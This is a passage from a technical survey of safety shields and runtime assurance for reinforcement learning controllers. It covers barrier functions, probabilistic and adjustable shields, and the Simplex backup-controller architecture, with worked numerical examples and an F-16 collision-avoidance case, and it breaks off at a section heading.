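
| Task | No shield: return | No shield: training crashes | Fixed shield: return | Adaptive shield: return |
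|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 111 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes, low noise | 10.0 | 103 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on varied tracks, regular slopes, high noise | 9.5 | 94 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 326 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 987 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

The adaptive shield recovered most of the return lost with the fixed one. In the bridge task, the robot with the adaptive shield learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge, whereas with the fixed shield it never learned to cross. In the aircraft task, the shield had to infer whether the other pilot was following the collision-avoidance rules, which is a simple case of inferring a hidden dynamics mode.

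The absence of crashes is less informative, because the simulated environments satisfied the shield's assumptions by design. On a real railway, engineers would have to justify the values of *F*, *k* and σ, and the guarantee would fail if one of them were too low. The budgets also add up across episodes, so a budget of 10<sup>−7</sup> per episode comes to 0.001 over 10,000.

The method needs an expert who can write the equations and guide the proofs. Of the 32 proof tasks in these examples, 27 needed little or no help, and an experienced user could complete each of the others in under an hour. Running the shield added at most 15% to the training time.

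### Learned dynamics with a backup controller

Sometimes engineers can't write down the equations at all. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a Gaussian process to learn the dynamics from data. A Gaussian process fits a smooth function to the data and gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty, which is wider where data are sparser.

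The shield also needs a simple backup controller and a region of safe states that the system, once inside, never leaves under this controller, whatever disturbances occur. When the agent proposes an action, the shield predicts what would happen if the system took that action once and then followed the backup controller for *N* steps. For each step it computes an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with probability at least 1 − ε<sub>*t*</sub>. It allows the action if every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last one lies within the backup controller's region. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

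The system can therefore leave the region as long as it is very likely to be able to return. The chance of a violation over a run of *T* steps is at most the sum of the risks of the individual steps, which gives the lower bound

$$\Pr(\text{the whole run is safe})\ \ge\ 1-\sum_{t=0}^{T}\varepsilon_t .$$

With a risk of 0.0001 per step, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is 0.90. Computing the ellipsoids from formulas takes much less computation than simulating many possible futures. At this risk level and 99% confidence, a sampling method would need about 46,000 simulated runs for each action it checks.

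The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and only under three further assumptions. The dynamics must be smooth enough that small changes in the state or action have limited effects. The Gaussian process must be well calibrated, so that its errors are proportionate to its predicted uncertainty. The predicted states must also be close to normally distributed. Goodall and Belardinelli checked this last assumption in experiments for most of their tasks but did not prove it.

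They tested the method on ten control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill and steering around obstacles. The theoretical lower bounds on the safety probability were between 0.90 and 0.99, and the measured probability at the end of training was 1.000 on every task. On seven of the ten tasks, the method earned the highest reward, counting ties, among the methods that were always safe, including two rivals that had exact models of the dynamics.

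Two algorithms for constrained learning sometimes received much higher rewards than the shielded agent by violating the constraint. When the cart had to move at a target speed while balancing the pole, one of them received a reward of 171 with a safety probability of 0.81, compared with a reward of 31 for the shielded agent.

Violations occurred before the Gaussian process was well calibrated, so the guarantee doesn't cover the start of training, when the agent collects the data the model needs. This is a serious gap for a real robot, although engineers could collect the first data with the backup controller alone.

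The hardest task was a one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables. The shield intervened at every step, so the robot stayed safe but the learned policy never controlled it. The backup controller's region was too small for the shield to confirm that the robot could return to it. Goodall and Belardinelli also derived the controller from the simulator's equations of motion. The method can learn the dynamics far from equilibrium, but someone still needs to know enough about the system to design a verified controller.

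### Learning the risk directly

*ProSh* works without a model of the dynamics or a backup controller supplied in advance. It trains a critic, a neural network that estimates the lowest expected cost achievable after each action. The agent's state includes a cost budget. If the critic estimates that the agent's proposed mixture of actions would exceed this budget, the shield increases the probability of the action with the lowest estimated cost.

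If the critic's error is at most Δ for every state and action, the expected discounted cost is at most

$$\text{budget}+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where γ<sub>*c*</sub> is the discount factor for costs. With γ<sub>*c*</sub> = 0.99, an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the bound, which is as large as the whole budget in four of the six test tasks. The true lowest cost is unknown in practice, so nobody can simply read off Δ. The bound also limits only an average cost, so it is weaker in kind than a limit on the probability of a violation. Unlike the optimality result, it does apply to environments with random transitions.

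In the tests, simulated robots had to limit their speed, stay within a boundary or avoid hazards. *ProSh* stayed below the cost limit throughout training on both speed tasks and, after a few steps, on both boundary tasks. On the two hazard tasks, its average cost was below the limit but close to it, and on one of them the spread of the three runs extended above the limit. The only competitor that was consistently safe on the hazard tasks earned almost no reward. These results are encouraging, but they depended on how well the critic learned in these environments.

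*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) compares three levels of knowledge within one design. At every level, one policy learns the task and another learns to minimize the probability of a violation. The shield allows an action only if the risk of taking it and then following the safer policy is below the limit for that step.

If the transition probabilities are known, this limits the total risk from the first step of training. If they are unknown, the program can estimate them by counting transitions. The guarantee then holds with high probability, but only after the agent has tried every action in every state a number of times proportional to

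$$\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon'}\right)^{2}|S|\,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta},$$

where *H* is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, ε′ the tolerated error in the risk, |*S*| and |*A*| the numbers of states and actions, and δ the allowed probability that the estimate is wrong. With *H* = 20 and ε′ = 0.001, the first factor alone is 400 million. In the third version, the program learns the risks directly without estimating any transitions. They converge to the correct values with probability 1, but the theorem gives no guarantee after any particular amount of training.

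All three versions assume that if an action is too risky, this will become apparent within a fixed number of steps. The assumption is reasonable for a submarine that will run out of oxygen, but less so for slow wear on a bearing.

Both learning versions reached the target safety level in almost all the small environments, but sometimes fell short in the larger ones. This suggests that the required number of visits is much higher than necessary. With known probabilities, the method obtained more reward than the shield by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall on all four tasks compared. That shield allows the best safe policy in theory, but learning to divide the risk budget proved difficult. A version with neural networks reduced violations in *Seaquest* but did not eliminate them.

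### Unseen states and late information

A shield can also have a correct model of the dynamics but no direct access to the current state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the state with a belief support, which is the set of all states the system could be in given the observations and actions so far. After each action, the new set contains every state that could follow from a state in the old set and that fits the new observation.

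The shield must compute a winning region of belief supports, which are the sets of states the system might be in, and allow an action only if every possible next belief support is in that region. Checking that each state is safe on its own isn't enough, because different states may require different actions. For example, a drone in fog might be either just west of one wall or just east of another, and in each place only flying away from the wall is safe. Both states are in the ordinary winning region, but no single action is safe in both.

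The shield needs to know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. If the specification only covers what to avoid, the model may include extra transitions as long as it contains every real one. If the agent must also be able to reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because an extra one could give the model a route to the goal that doesn't exist in the real system.

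Under these conditions the guarantee is still certain, but the shield is more cautious and requires much more computation, since 20 states already have about a million possible belief supports. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also starts from this exponentially large model.

Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six grid worlds in which the agent could see only part of its surroundings. Without a shield, agents took unsafe actions during training even when they received the belief support as an extra input, and sometimes after training. The shielded agents were safe and often learned faster. When the researchers phased the shield out gradually after training, the agents kept most of their gains. Switching it off suddenly worked less well because the agents had come to rely on it.

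Delays require a similar remedy. If observations arrive δ steps late, the shield receives an old state, and the agent has already sent δ actions whose effects are not yet visible. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) treats this as a game in which the agent must commit to its actions δ steps in advance. The shield checks each new action against the last observed state and the actions sent since then. For the car at 15 meters per second, braking therefore starts 7.5 meters earlier.

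*Towards Responsible AI* describes tests of such shields in the driving simulator Carla, where they had to prevent collisions with pedestrians and with other cars at intersections. The guarantee is again certain as long as no delay exceeds the worst case in the model. Assuming a longer delay makes the shield stricter, because the environment has more time to act before the agent can respond. In some states, no safe action may remain.

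## Permitting or blocking compared with graded control

A permit-or-block shield returns the set of actions allowed in the current state. It treats an action that is only just safe the same as one that carries no danger. Graded control instead returns a correction whose size depends on how close the danger is. For example, it leaves a drone's speed unchanged far from a wall and reduces it more as the drone gets closer.

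Projection, described earlier, falls between the two. The size of its correction varies, but it depends on how far the agent's proposed action lies outside the allowed set. Projection becomes graded control in the sense used here if the allowed set shrinks as the system gets closer to danger.

### What can vary by degree

Designers can grade four different things:

- **The magnitude of the action.** The drone may approach the wall at 1 meter per second instead of 5.
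- **The probabilities over actions.** The drone flies east with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5.
- **The accepted risk.** The shield accepts a 3% risk of a crash on an urgent flight and 1% on a routine one.
- **The price of intervening.** The shield overrides the agent only if the expected benefit outweighs a cost charged for each override.

Magnitude and probability concern what the agent does at a given step. Accepted risk and the penalty for intervening are part of the shield's decision rule, whose output may still be either to permit or to block an action.

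### Barrier functions

Engineers often use a control barrier function to adjust continuous speeds and forces by degrees. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) starts from a function *h* that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a drone near a wall, *h* can be the distance to the wall in meters.

In the 1940s, Nagumo proved that a system stays in the safe set exactly if *h* does not decrease whenever it equals zero. This condition applies only at the boundary, so it does not limit how fast the drone may approach. Some later versions required that *h* never decrease at all, which would forbid a drone 10 meters from the wall ever to fly closer. The modern condition is less strict:

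$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here *x* is the state, *u* the control input and $\dot h$ the rate at which *h* changes. The function α is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. The distance may therefore fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all once it reaches zero.

With α(*h*) = 0.5*h*, the drone's approach speed may be at most 0.5*h*, which is 5 meters per second at a distance of 10 meters and 1 meter per second at 2 meters. If the drone starts 10 meters away and always flies at the limit, its distance after *t* seconds is 10*e*<sup>−0.5*t*</sup> meters. The distance is 3.7 meters after two seconds and 7 centimeters after ten, and it never reaches zero.

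A barrier filter applies this condition to any existing controller. If *k*(*x*) is the controller's command, the filter executes

$$\arg\min_{u}\ \tfrac12\lVert u-k(x)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha(h(x)).$$

If the agent keeps proposing 4 meters per second, the filter changes nothing until the drone is 8 meters from the wall, then reduces the speed to 3 meters per second at 6 meters and 1 meter per second at 2 meters. For systems in which the input enters the equations of motion linearly, the filter calculates its correction by solving a quadratic program, which a computer can do quickly enough for the control loop.

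Ames and colleagues report two main theorems, both of which require that the gradient of *h* not vanish on the boundary. The first is that any sufficiently smooth controller that meets the condition keeps the system in the safe set and brings it back if noise or a modeling error pushes it out. For example, let *h* be the distance to a line one meter in front of the wall, and suppose a gust pushes the drone 20 centimeters past that line. Then *h* is −0.2, and the condition requires the drone to retreat at no less than 0.1 meters per second. The second theorem is a converse for closed and bounded safe sets. If some controller can keep the system inside such a set, then *h* meets the condition for some α, so the method does not exclude any such set that could be made safe.

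The theorems describe continuous control, but real controllers issue commands at intervals. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the corresponding requirement, α(*h*) < *h*/Δ*t*, for commands issued every Δ*t* seconds. With α(*h*) = 0.5*h*, the interval must be shorter than two seconds. If the drone received a command only every three seconds, it could set off at 5 meters per second from 10 meters away and hit the wall before the next command.

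The example also assumes the drone can change its speed instantly. Following the limit from 10 meters away requires braking at 2.5 m/s². A drone that can brake at only 2 m/s² cannot follow the limit, even though it could stop within 6.25 meters. Its designers need a function *h* that accounts for speed, such as the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Hsu and colleagues note that finding a valid barrier function is often difficult, and the known methods work only for restricted classes of systems. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, and a fallback for when the optimization fails.

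### Abrupt and gradual intervention

Hsu and colleagues treat barrier filters and several kinds of shield as versions of one design, the safety filter, which has a monitor, an intervention scheme and a fallback policy. The monitor checks whether the fallback policy could still keep the system safe after the proposed action, and the intervention scheme determines what the system does if the check fails.

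The least restrictive filter uses a value function *V*(*x*), the smallest safety margin the system reaches after starting from state *x* if the controller acts as well as possible and disturbances are as bad as possible. States with *V*(*x*) ≥ 0 form the largest safe set, which corresponds to the winning region of a safety game. The filter allows a command if *V* would stay at or above zero under every disturbance, and otherwise switches to the best safety maneuver.

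This filter only permits or blocks, even though *V* is a matter of degree. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs, who worked on pursuit games in the 1950s and 1960s, distinguished games of kind, such as whether a pursuer catches an evader, from games of degree, such as how close the pursuer gets. He showed that a game of degree can represent any game of kind. The switching filter solves the game of degree but uses only the sign of the solution.

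A filter that only permits or blocks actions can cause jerky motion. If an agent keeps trying to leave the safe set, the filter brakes hard at the boundary, the agent accelerates again as soon as it can, and the cycle repeats. Control engineers call this chatter. A barrier filter avoids it by slowing the system gradually.

If *V* is continuously differentiable, it is also a valid barrier function for the largest safe set. Engineers can then compute *V* once and choose either kind of intervention. In general, computing *V* is practical only for systems with up to six continuous state variables. For larger systems, engineers usually accept a smaller safe set.

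Both kinds of filter are called "minimal", but in different senses. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) calls a shield minimally intervening if it intervenes only when disturbances could otherwise push the system out of the region where the shield can guarantee safety. The switching filter meets this standard, but the barrier filter in the drone example does not, because it starts slowing the drone at 8 meters even if the drone could brake much later and still stop in time. The barrier filter is minimal in the sense that it makes each correction as small as its condition allows, though it corrects earlier and more often than the switching filter.

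Whether blocking or graded control is preferable depends on how disruptive an intervention is. For a warehouse robot with nothing fragile on board, a rare hard stop may be fine. A human driver is likely to mind more if the shield suddenly takes control of the car. *Safety with Agency* (2025) presents a filter for assisted motor racing that modifies the driver's actions as little as possible. The filter builds on value functions and barrier functions and needs no explicit model of the driver's intentions.

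### Making unsafe actions less likely

Actions such as "left" and "brake" have no magnitude to scale, but a shield can still change how likely the agent is to choose them. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, do this for agents whose sensors are uncertain. A camera might report an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8. The designers write safety rules as a probabilistic logic program, which combines them with the sensor readings and computes the probability *p*(*s*, *a*) that action *a* is safe in state *s*. The shield then multiplies the agent's probability for each action by this number and rescales the results to add up to 1:

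$$\pi^+(a\mid s)=\frac{p(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b}p(s,b)\,\pi(b\mid s)}.$$

Suppose the agent accelerates or brakes with probability 0.5 each. There is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and if there is, accelerating causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, while braking is always safe. The shield multiplies each action's probability by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This lowers the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.14/0.64, or about 0.22, and the chance of a crash at this step from 36% to about 16%.

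Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original in every state. If *p* is the safety probability of an action drawn from the original policy, the original policy is safe with probability E[*p*] and the shielded one with probability E[*p*²]/E[*p*]. The second probability is never smaller, because E[*p*²] − E[*p*]² is a variance and so cannot be negative. It is larger only if the available actions differ in safety, so the shield changes nothing if, for example, every action is safe with probability 0.5.

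If all the safety probabilities are 0 or 1, the formula reduces to masking. In that case, Yang and colleagues prove that their learning method converges to an optimal policy. With uncertain sensors, the agent may still take unsafe actions and be rewarded for them, so Yang and colleagues add a penalty that grows as the shielded policy becomes less safe.

The tests of the method used a star-collecting game, a version of *Pac-Man* and a car-racing game. With noisy sensors, an agent using the method committed 51% fewer violations than an unshielded agent and 25% fewer than an agent whose shield rounded each sensor reading to yes or no. It also earned a slightly higher average reward than either.

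The permit-or-block shield in this comparison is weaker than the classical shields described earlier, because its rules cover only the agent's immediate surroundings. In the racing game it caused 18% more violations than no shield at all, even with perfect sensors, because the sensors did not capture the car's inertia. A shield computed from a safety game that included speed would not have this fault. The experiments support using the sensors' uncertainty instead of discarding it, but they are not evidence against permit-or-block shields in general.

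Looking further ahead helped the graded shield too. In *Pac-Man*, extending the rules from one step to three cut the normalized number of violations from 0.82 to 0.57, but the compiled program grew from 116 elements to 8,246. With four steps, it reached 373,676 elements and took 27 seconds to evaluate.

Ascari and colleagues avoid this growth by applying the same formula to the multi-step options described earlier. The weight of an option is the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps. For example, an option with ten steps, each safe with probability 0.99, has a weight of about 0.90. In a simulated city where the agent was forced to repeat its previous move 30% of the time, weighting options led to 98% fewer violations than weighting single steps when the weights were learned beforehand, and 75% fewer when they were learned during training. Some violations still occurred,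 even though the rules were correct and the sensors were free of noise.

### A shield with adjustable strength

The STARs shield by Anand and colleagues also shifts probabilities, but it never lets an unsafe action through. It is based on a strategy template, which can forbid unsafe actions and require the agent to eventually stop taking certain others, called co-live actions. The template can also require that, if the agent keeps returning to certain states, it keeps taking one of the required actions there.

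The shield counts how often the agent has taken each co-live action. For each group of required actions, it counts how often the agent has passed through the relevant states since it last took one of them. If the agent's policy gives action *a* probability μ(*a*), the shield first computes

$$\mu''(a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe},\\ \mu(a)-\gamma\cdot\text{count} & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live},\\ \mu(a)+\gamma\cdot\text{count} & \text{if } a \text{ is required},\\ \mu(a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

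The parameter γ sets the strength of enforcement. The shield then replaces negative values with zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Finally, it removes every action whose probability is at or below a small threshold θ and rescales again.

In an example state, a neutral action has probability 0.6, a required action that the agent has neglected three times has 0.3, and an unsafe action has 0.1. With γ = 0.1, the required action's weight rises to 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.6, equal to the neutral action's, so each gets probability 0.5 once the unsafe action is excluded. With γ = 0.5, the weight rises to 1.8, and rescaling gives the required action probability 1.8/2.4 = 0.75.

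| Enforcement strength γ | Neutral action | Required action | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

The pressure increases with each visit on which the agent neglects the required action, and the threshold θ ensures that the agent can't put it off forever. With θ = 0.05, the shield removes the neutral action after 111 such visits if γ = 0.1, and after 23 if γ = 0.5. The counter returns to zero once the agent takes the required action.

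The formula fails if the agent assigns probability 1 to an unsafe action, because nothing is left to rescale. Anand and colleagues suggest adding a small amount to every action's probability beforehand.

The shielded agent provably satisfies the whole specification, including its liveness part, if it starts in the winning region and γ is positive. This holds on every run if the shield treats random outcomes as adversarial, and with probability 1 if it treats them as random.

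Other theorems show that interference can be kept small. For any run length and tolerance, some values of γ and θ keep every history up to that length that is compatible with the specification nearly as likely as before. If the winning region contains every state, suitable values also keep the agent's discounted reward as close as desired to its original level. The theorem for average reward over an infinite run also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. It covers specifications that require the agent to keep revisiting certain states. These theorems prove that suitable values exist but do not specify them.

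Anand and colleagues tested the STARs shield in FactoryBot, a simulated robot in a grid with walls. They generated 383 grids, trained the robot on each to maximize its average reward, and then required it to keep returning to a target region. They compared the shield with a simple method that makes the robot's choices more random, so that it eventually reaches the region by chance. Over 100,000 steps, the robot visited the region far more often with the shield, at a similar reward. The random method could not raise visits above a low level.

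A higher γ produced more visits and less reward. The effect was stronger when the target region was far from the rewarding cells, because each visit kept the robot away from those cells for longer. These results show that the adjustment works as intended. The experiments did not compare the shield with other liveness shields, because the software for those was not available to the researchers.

### Putting a price on interventions

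A quantitative shield weighs the benefit of each intervention against a cost. In the traffic-light example from *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020), a learned controller directs traffic across a city, and a local shield at a junction may change the controller's commands. One cost measures how badly the junction is performing, for instance by the length of its queues, and another measures how much the shield interferes. Solving an MDP with both costs produces the shield.

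A simple way to combine them is to minimize the long-run average of

$$\lambda\,c_{\text{interference}}+(1-\lambda)\,c_{\text{performance}},$$

where λ lies between 0 and 1. If each override costs 1 and reduces the total queue cost by Δ, it is worthwhile when Δ > λ/(1 − λ). The shield then needs a benefit of more than 0.25 to intervene when λ = 0.2, and more than 4 when λ = 0.8. A designer who trusts the learned controller can choose a high λ.

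In traffic simulations, this kind of shield usually changed well under 10% of the controller's commands. It also reduced waiting times, most clearly in rush-hour traffic that was absent from the controller's training. When another controller left a light stuck on red, the shield got traffic moving again with only 20 overrides.

A long-run average is a sensible measure of queues, but minimizing it doesn't rule out accidents. A single collision adds nothing to an average over infinitely many steps, so a shield could achieve the lowest possible average and still allow one. To rule out collisions, designers have to remove the unsafe actions first and apply the penalties only to the remaining actions.

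*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) takes this approach in a cruise-control example. The shield always replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, and the paper compares ways of choosing the replacement. Compared with random replacement, choosing actions to minimize interventions reduced them by 15% but raised the driving cost by 4%. Choosing actions to minimize the driving cost lowered it by 5% but led to 29% more interventions. An agent trained under the shield from the start had a 39% lower cost than the random-replacement baseline, so in this case training with the shield mattered much more than the choice of replacement.

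### Whether shields can only permit or block

Yang and colleagues write that existing shielding approaches treat an action in a given state as either safe or unsafe. This is true of the classical shield, which computes exactly one set of allowed actions per state. It is also largely true of the probabilistic shields by Jansen and colleagues, which measure risk by degree but then use a threshold to allow or block each action.

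Not all shields simply permit or block actions. The quantitative shield of 2020 decides by comparing costs, and the probabilistic logic and STARs shields return new probabilities instead of a yes-or-no decision. Whether a barrier filter is also an exception depends partly on how it is described. At any given distance from the wall, it allows some speeds and forbids others, but the speed limit falls smoothly as the drone approaches.

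### Adjusting thresholds during operation

Anand and colleagues designed γ and θ so that operators can change the strictness of a shield while the system is running. For example, an operator can keep γ low while a robot's battery is full and raise it when the robot urgently needs to reach the charging station. Changing γ doesn't affect safety, because the shield always gives unsafe actions probability zero. But the liveness guarantee depends on γ, because if the operator leaves it at zero, the shield no longer pushes the robot toward the station.

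A risk threshold is harder to adjust because it is part of the safety guarantee. Suppose a shield limits the probability of a violation at step *t* to ε<sub>*t*</sub>, whatever has happened before. The sum of these limits bounds the risk of the whole run, so an operator can move risk from one step to another as long as the sum stays within the total. With a total of 0.01 for 100 steps, each step gets 0.0001 on average. If the operator allows 0.0005 for each of ten steps through a narrow passage, that uses half the total and leaves about 0.00006 for each of the other 90. Raising the threshold whenever it is inconvenient, without lowering it elsewhere, removes the limit on the total.

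Tightening a threshold can also leave the shield with no action to permit. If an operator lowers an absolute threshold from 0.05 to 0.03 while the drone is where even the safest action has a risk of 0.04, the shield has to use its fallback.

### When grading keeps a guarantee

Grading preserves an absolute guarantee if the hard prohibition stays in place and the shield grades only the remaining choices, often called the slack. For a classical shield with weights added, this means

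$$\pi^+(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \begin{cases}w(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } a\in\text{allowed}(s),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where the weights *w*(*s*, *a*) can be any positive numbers and the agent gives at least one allowed action a positive probability. Every action the agent can take still leads back into the winning region, so the earlier proof applies unchanged.

For example, the drone two cells west of a wall may fly north, south or west, but not east. Suppose its policy gives north, south, west and east probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. A shield that blocks east and triples the weight of west, so that the drone is more likely to move away from the wall, changes these to about 0.44, 0.22, 0.33 and 0. A poor choice of weights could make the drone slow or indecisive, but it could not make it hit the wall, because the probability of flying east would still be 0.

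Hsu and colleagues prove the same point for safety filters in their main theorem. If the system starts in a state that the monitor accepts as safe, the guarantee holds for any intervention scheme that executes only actions the monitor accepts. Engineers can therefore replace an abrupt intervention with a gradual one without proving safety again from the beginning.

A shield that only makes unsafe actions less likely can still leave a high risk over a long run. Even if it reduces the probability of a fatal action from 0.1 to 0.001 per step, the remaining risk adds up, as it did with the failing motor in the earlier example. Unlike shields with a risk budget, reweighting alone does not track this total.

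Giving an action probability zero is also not enough if the shield checks only the next step. A logic shield that blocks driving onto the grass in the next step can still let a car enter a bend too fast to stay on the road. A shield based on a winning region or a valid barrier function would prevent the car from entering the bend at that speed.

Some adaptive filters relax the prohibition itself by using a person's observed behavior to narrow the range of movements they guard against. For example, a robot might pass closer to a pedestrian who has been walking steadily in one direction. Hsu and colleagues point out that such filters usually lose the guarantee of constant safety unless designers assume more about human behavior. If the pedestrian suddenly turns around, the robot may already be too close to avoid a collision.

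## Handing control to a backup controller

The shields described so far correct one action at a time, and the agent chooses again at the next step. Engineers can also let a second controller take over completely until the danger has passed. This design, known as the Simplex architecture, is a form of what aerospace engineers call run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for any mechanism that checks an unverified primary controller's output during operation and replaces or modifies it when safety requires. Shields and barrier filters also fit this definition.

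### An F-16 over Arizona

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at over 400 knots and nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic voice warned of the altitude. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student to recover as the F-16 passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over. It rolled the wings level and pulled up, ending the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

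While the pilot flies, Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery started now. It compares this path with a digital terrain map that has an added safety buffer, and starts the recovery if the path would touch the buffer. On the F-16, the recovery is always a roll to wings level and a pull-up at 5 g. The system doesn't depend on why the aircraft is diving, so it works equally well whether the pilot is unconscious or distracted.

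### Two controllers and a switch

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex in the 1990s. It has a primary controller that performs well but is unverified, a simple backup controller, a monitor that detects approaching violations, and a switch between the two controllers. In the F-16 the primary controller is the pilot, and in a learning system it is the trained policy. Engineers verify only the other three parts, so they can update the policy without repeating the safety proof. In 2017 the standards organization ASTM published a standard for unmanned aircraft based on this design. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, also bases its runtime protection on Simplex, because testing and verification before deployment cannot cover every situation.

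Simplex is the most basic system with two modes of control. Either the primary controller or the backup controls the system, and the physics and safety specification are the same in both modes.

The backup's abilities determine which states count as safe. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state recoverable if the backup, taking over in that state, keeps the system within its safety limits from then on. The winning region of a safety game also includes states from which only some other strategy would work. Suppose a drone's backup controller can only brake, at 2 m/s². At 6 m/s, the drone needs 9 meters to stop, so a state with a lamp post 6 meters ahead is not recoverable. That state can still be in the winning region, because a different controller may be able to swerve around the post.

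Simplex therefore has to intervene earlier than a maximally permissive shield, but engineers only have to analyze one controller instead of every possible strategy. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates alarms for robots run by vision-language-action models, likewise warns against treating recoverability as a property of the robot's state alone, because it also depends on the recovery controller and the deadline.

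Simplex and shielding overlap. A Simplex system that checks each command and decides again at every step which controller to use is a post-shield whose replacement actions all come from the backup controller. The two differ more clearly when the backup keeps control for many steps and carries out a whole maneuver.

### Deriving the switching condition

The monitor must switch while the system is still recoverable, and it has to allow for three delays. Its measurement is already τ<sub>sense</sub> seconds old, its next decision comes Δ*t* seconds later, and a switch takes τ<sub>switch</sub> seconds to take effect. If the monitor leaves the primary controller in charge now, the backup cannot take over until

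$$\tau=\tau_{\text{sense}}+\Delta t+\tau_{\text{switch}}$$

seconds after the measurement. Let *R* be the set of recoverable states and Reach<sub>τ</sub>(*x*) the set of all states that the system could enter within τ seconds of the measured state *x*, whatever the primary controller does. The monitor may leave the primary controller in charge only if

$$\text{Reach}_\tau(x)\subseteq R.$$

If this holds, the system will still be in *R* at the next opportunity to switch, and the monitor will have repeated the check by then. If the new check succeeds, the same argument applies to the next interval. If it fails, the backup takes over while the system is still in a recoverable state. The system therefore never violates its limits, as long as it starts in a state that passes the check and the model is correct.

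For the drone flying toward a wall at 6 meters per second, suppose τ is half a second and the primary controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². In half a second, the drone could travel 3.25 meters and reach 7 meters per second, and it would then need 12.25 meters to stop. The monitor must therefore switch at 15.5 meters from the wall, although the drone could stop in 9 meters if it braked at once. If the monitor can verify that the primary controller's commands will hold the speed constant for that half second, it can wait until 12 meters.

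Checking the actual command in this way lets the system switch to the backup controller later. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a simpler method, which shrinks the recoverable set by a fixed margin based on the state's fastest possible rate of change and the length of a time step. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) automates the proofs that a monitor samples often enough and that the system returns to a lower level of risk within a set time.

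### Checking whether a state is recoverable

Engineers can compute the recoverable set before operation, but this becomes intractable for complex systems. The alternative is to simulate the backup controller during operation, as Auto GCAS does. If φ(*t*; *x*) is the state after *t* seconds of backup control starting from *x*, then *x* is recoverable if

$$\varphi(t;x)\ \text{is within the limits for all } 0\le t\le T\quad\text{and}\quad \varphi(T;x)\in C_b,$$

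where *C<sub>b</sub>* is a set of states in which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. A car can come to rest, a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. A short simulation can thus establish safety for an unlimited time.

Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation adapts more easily to changes in the model or the surroundings, because engineers need only update its parameters. But its predictions become more sensitive to noise as the horizon grows. For an uncertain system, the monitor has to check every path the backup controller might produce. The Gaussian process shield described earlier does this approximately, with a learned model.

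With simulation, a system can also use a backup that nobody has verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with runtime checks. If the backup fails to produce a new safe plan, the system can follow the last plan that passed the checks. In one case study, groups of simulated F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

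A compromise is to do part of the analysis beforehand and finish it during operation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) does this for a vehicle that must stay within 1 meter of its path. The backup intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. Computing the safe region took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, within the 50 milliseconds available per control step.

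Some systems have several backup maneuvers. An air collision avoidance system for fighter aircraft considers nine, and the monitor can wait until the last usable one is about to become unavailable. But different hazards can require conflicting maneuvers. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, a system with separate backups may prioritize avoiding the ground and let the aircraft cross the boundary. An integrated system can look for a maneuver that satisfies both requirements, but it costs more to develop.

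### Switching too early

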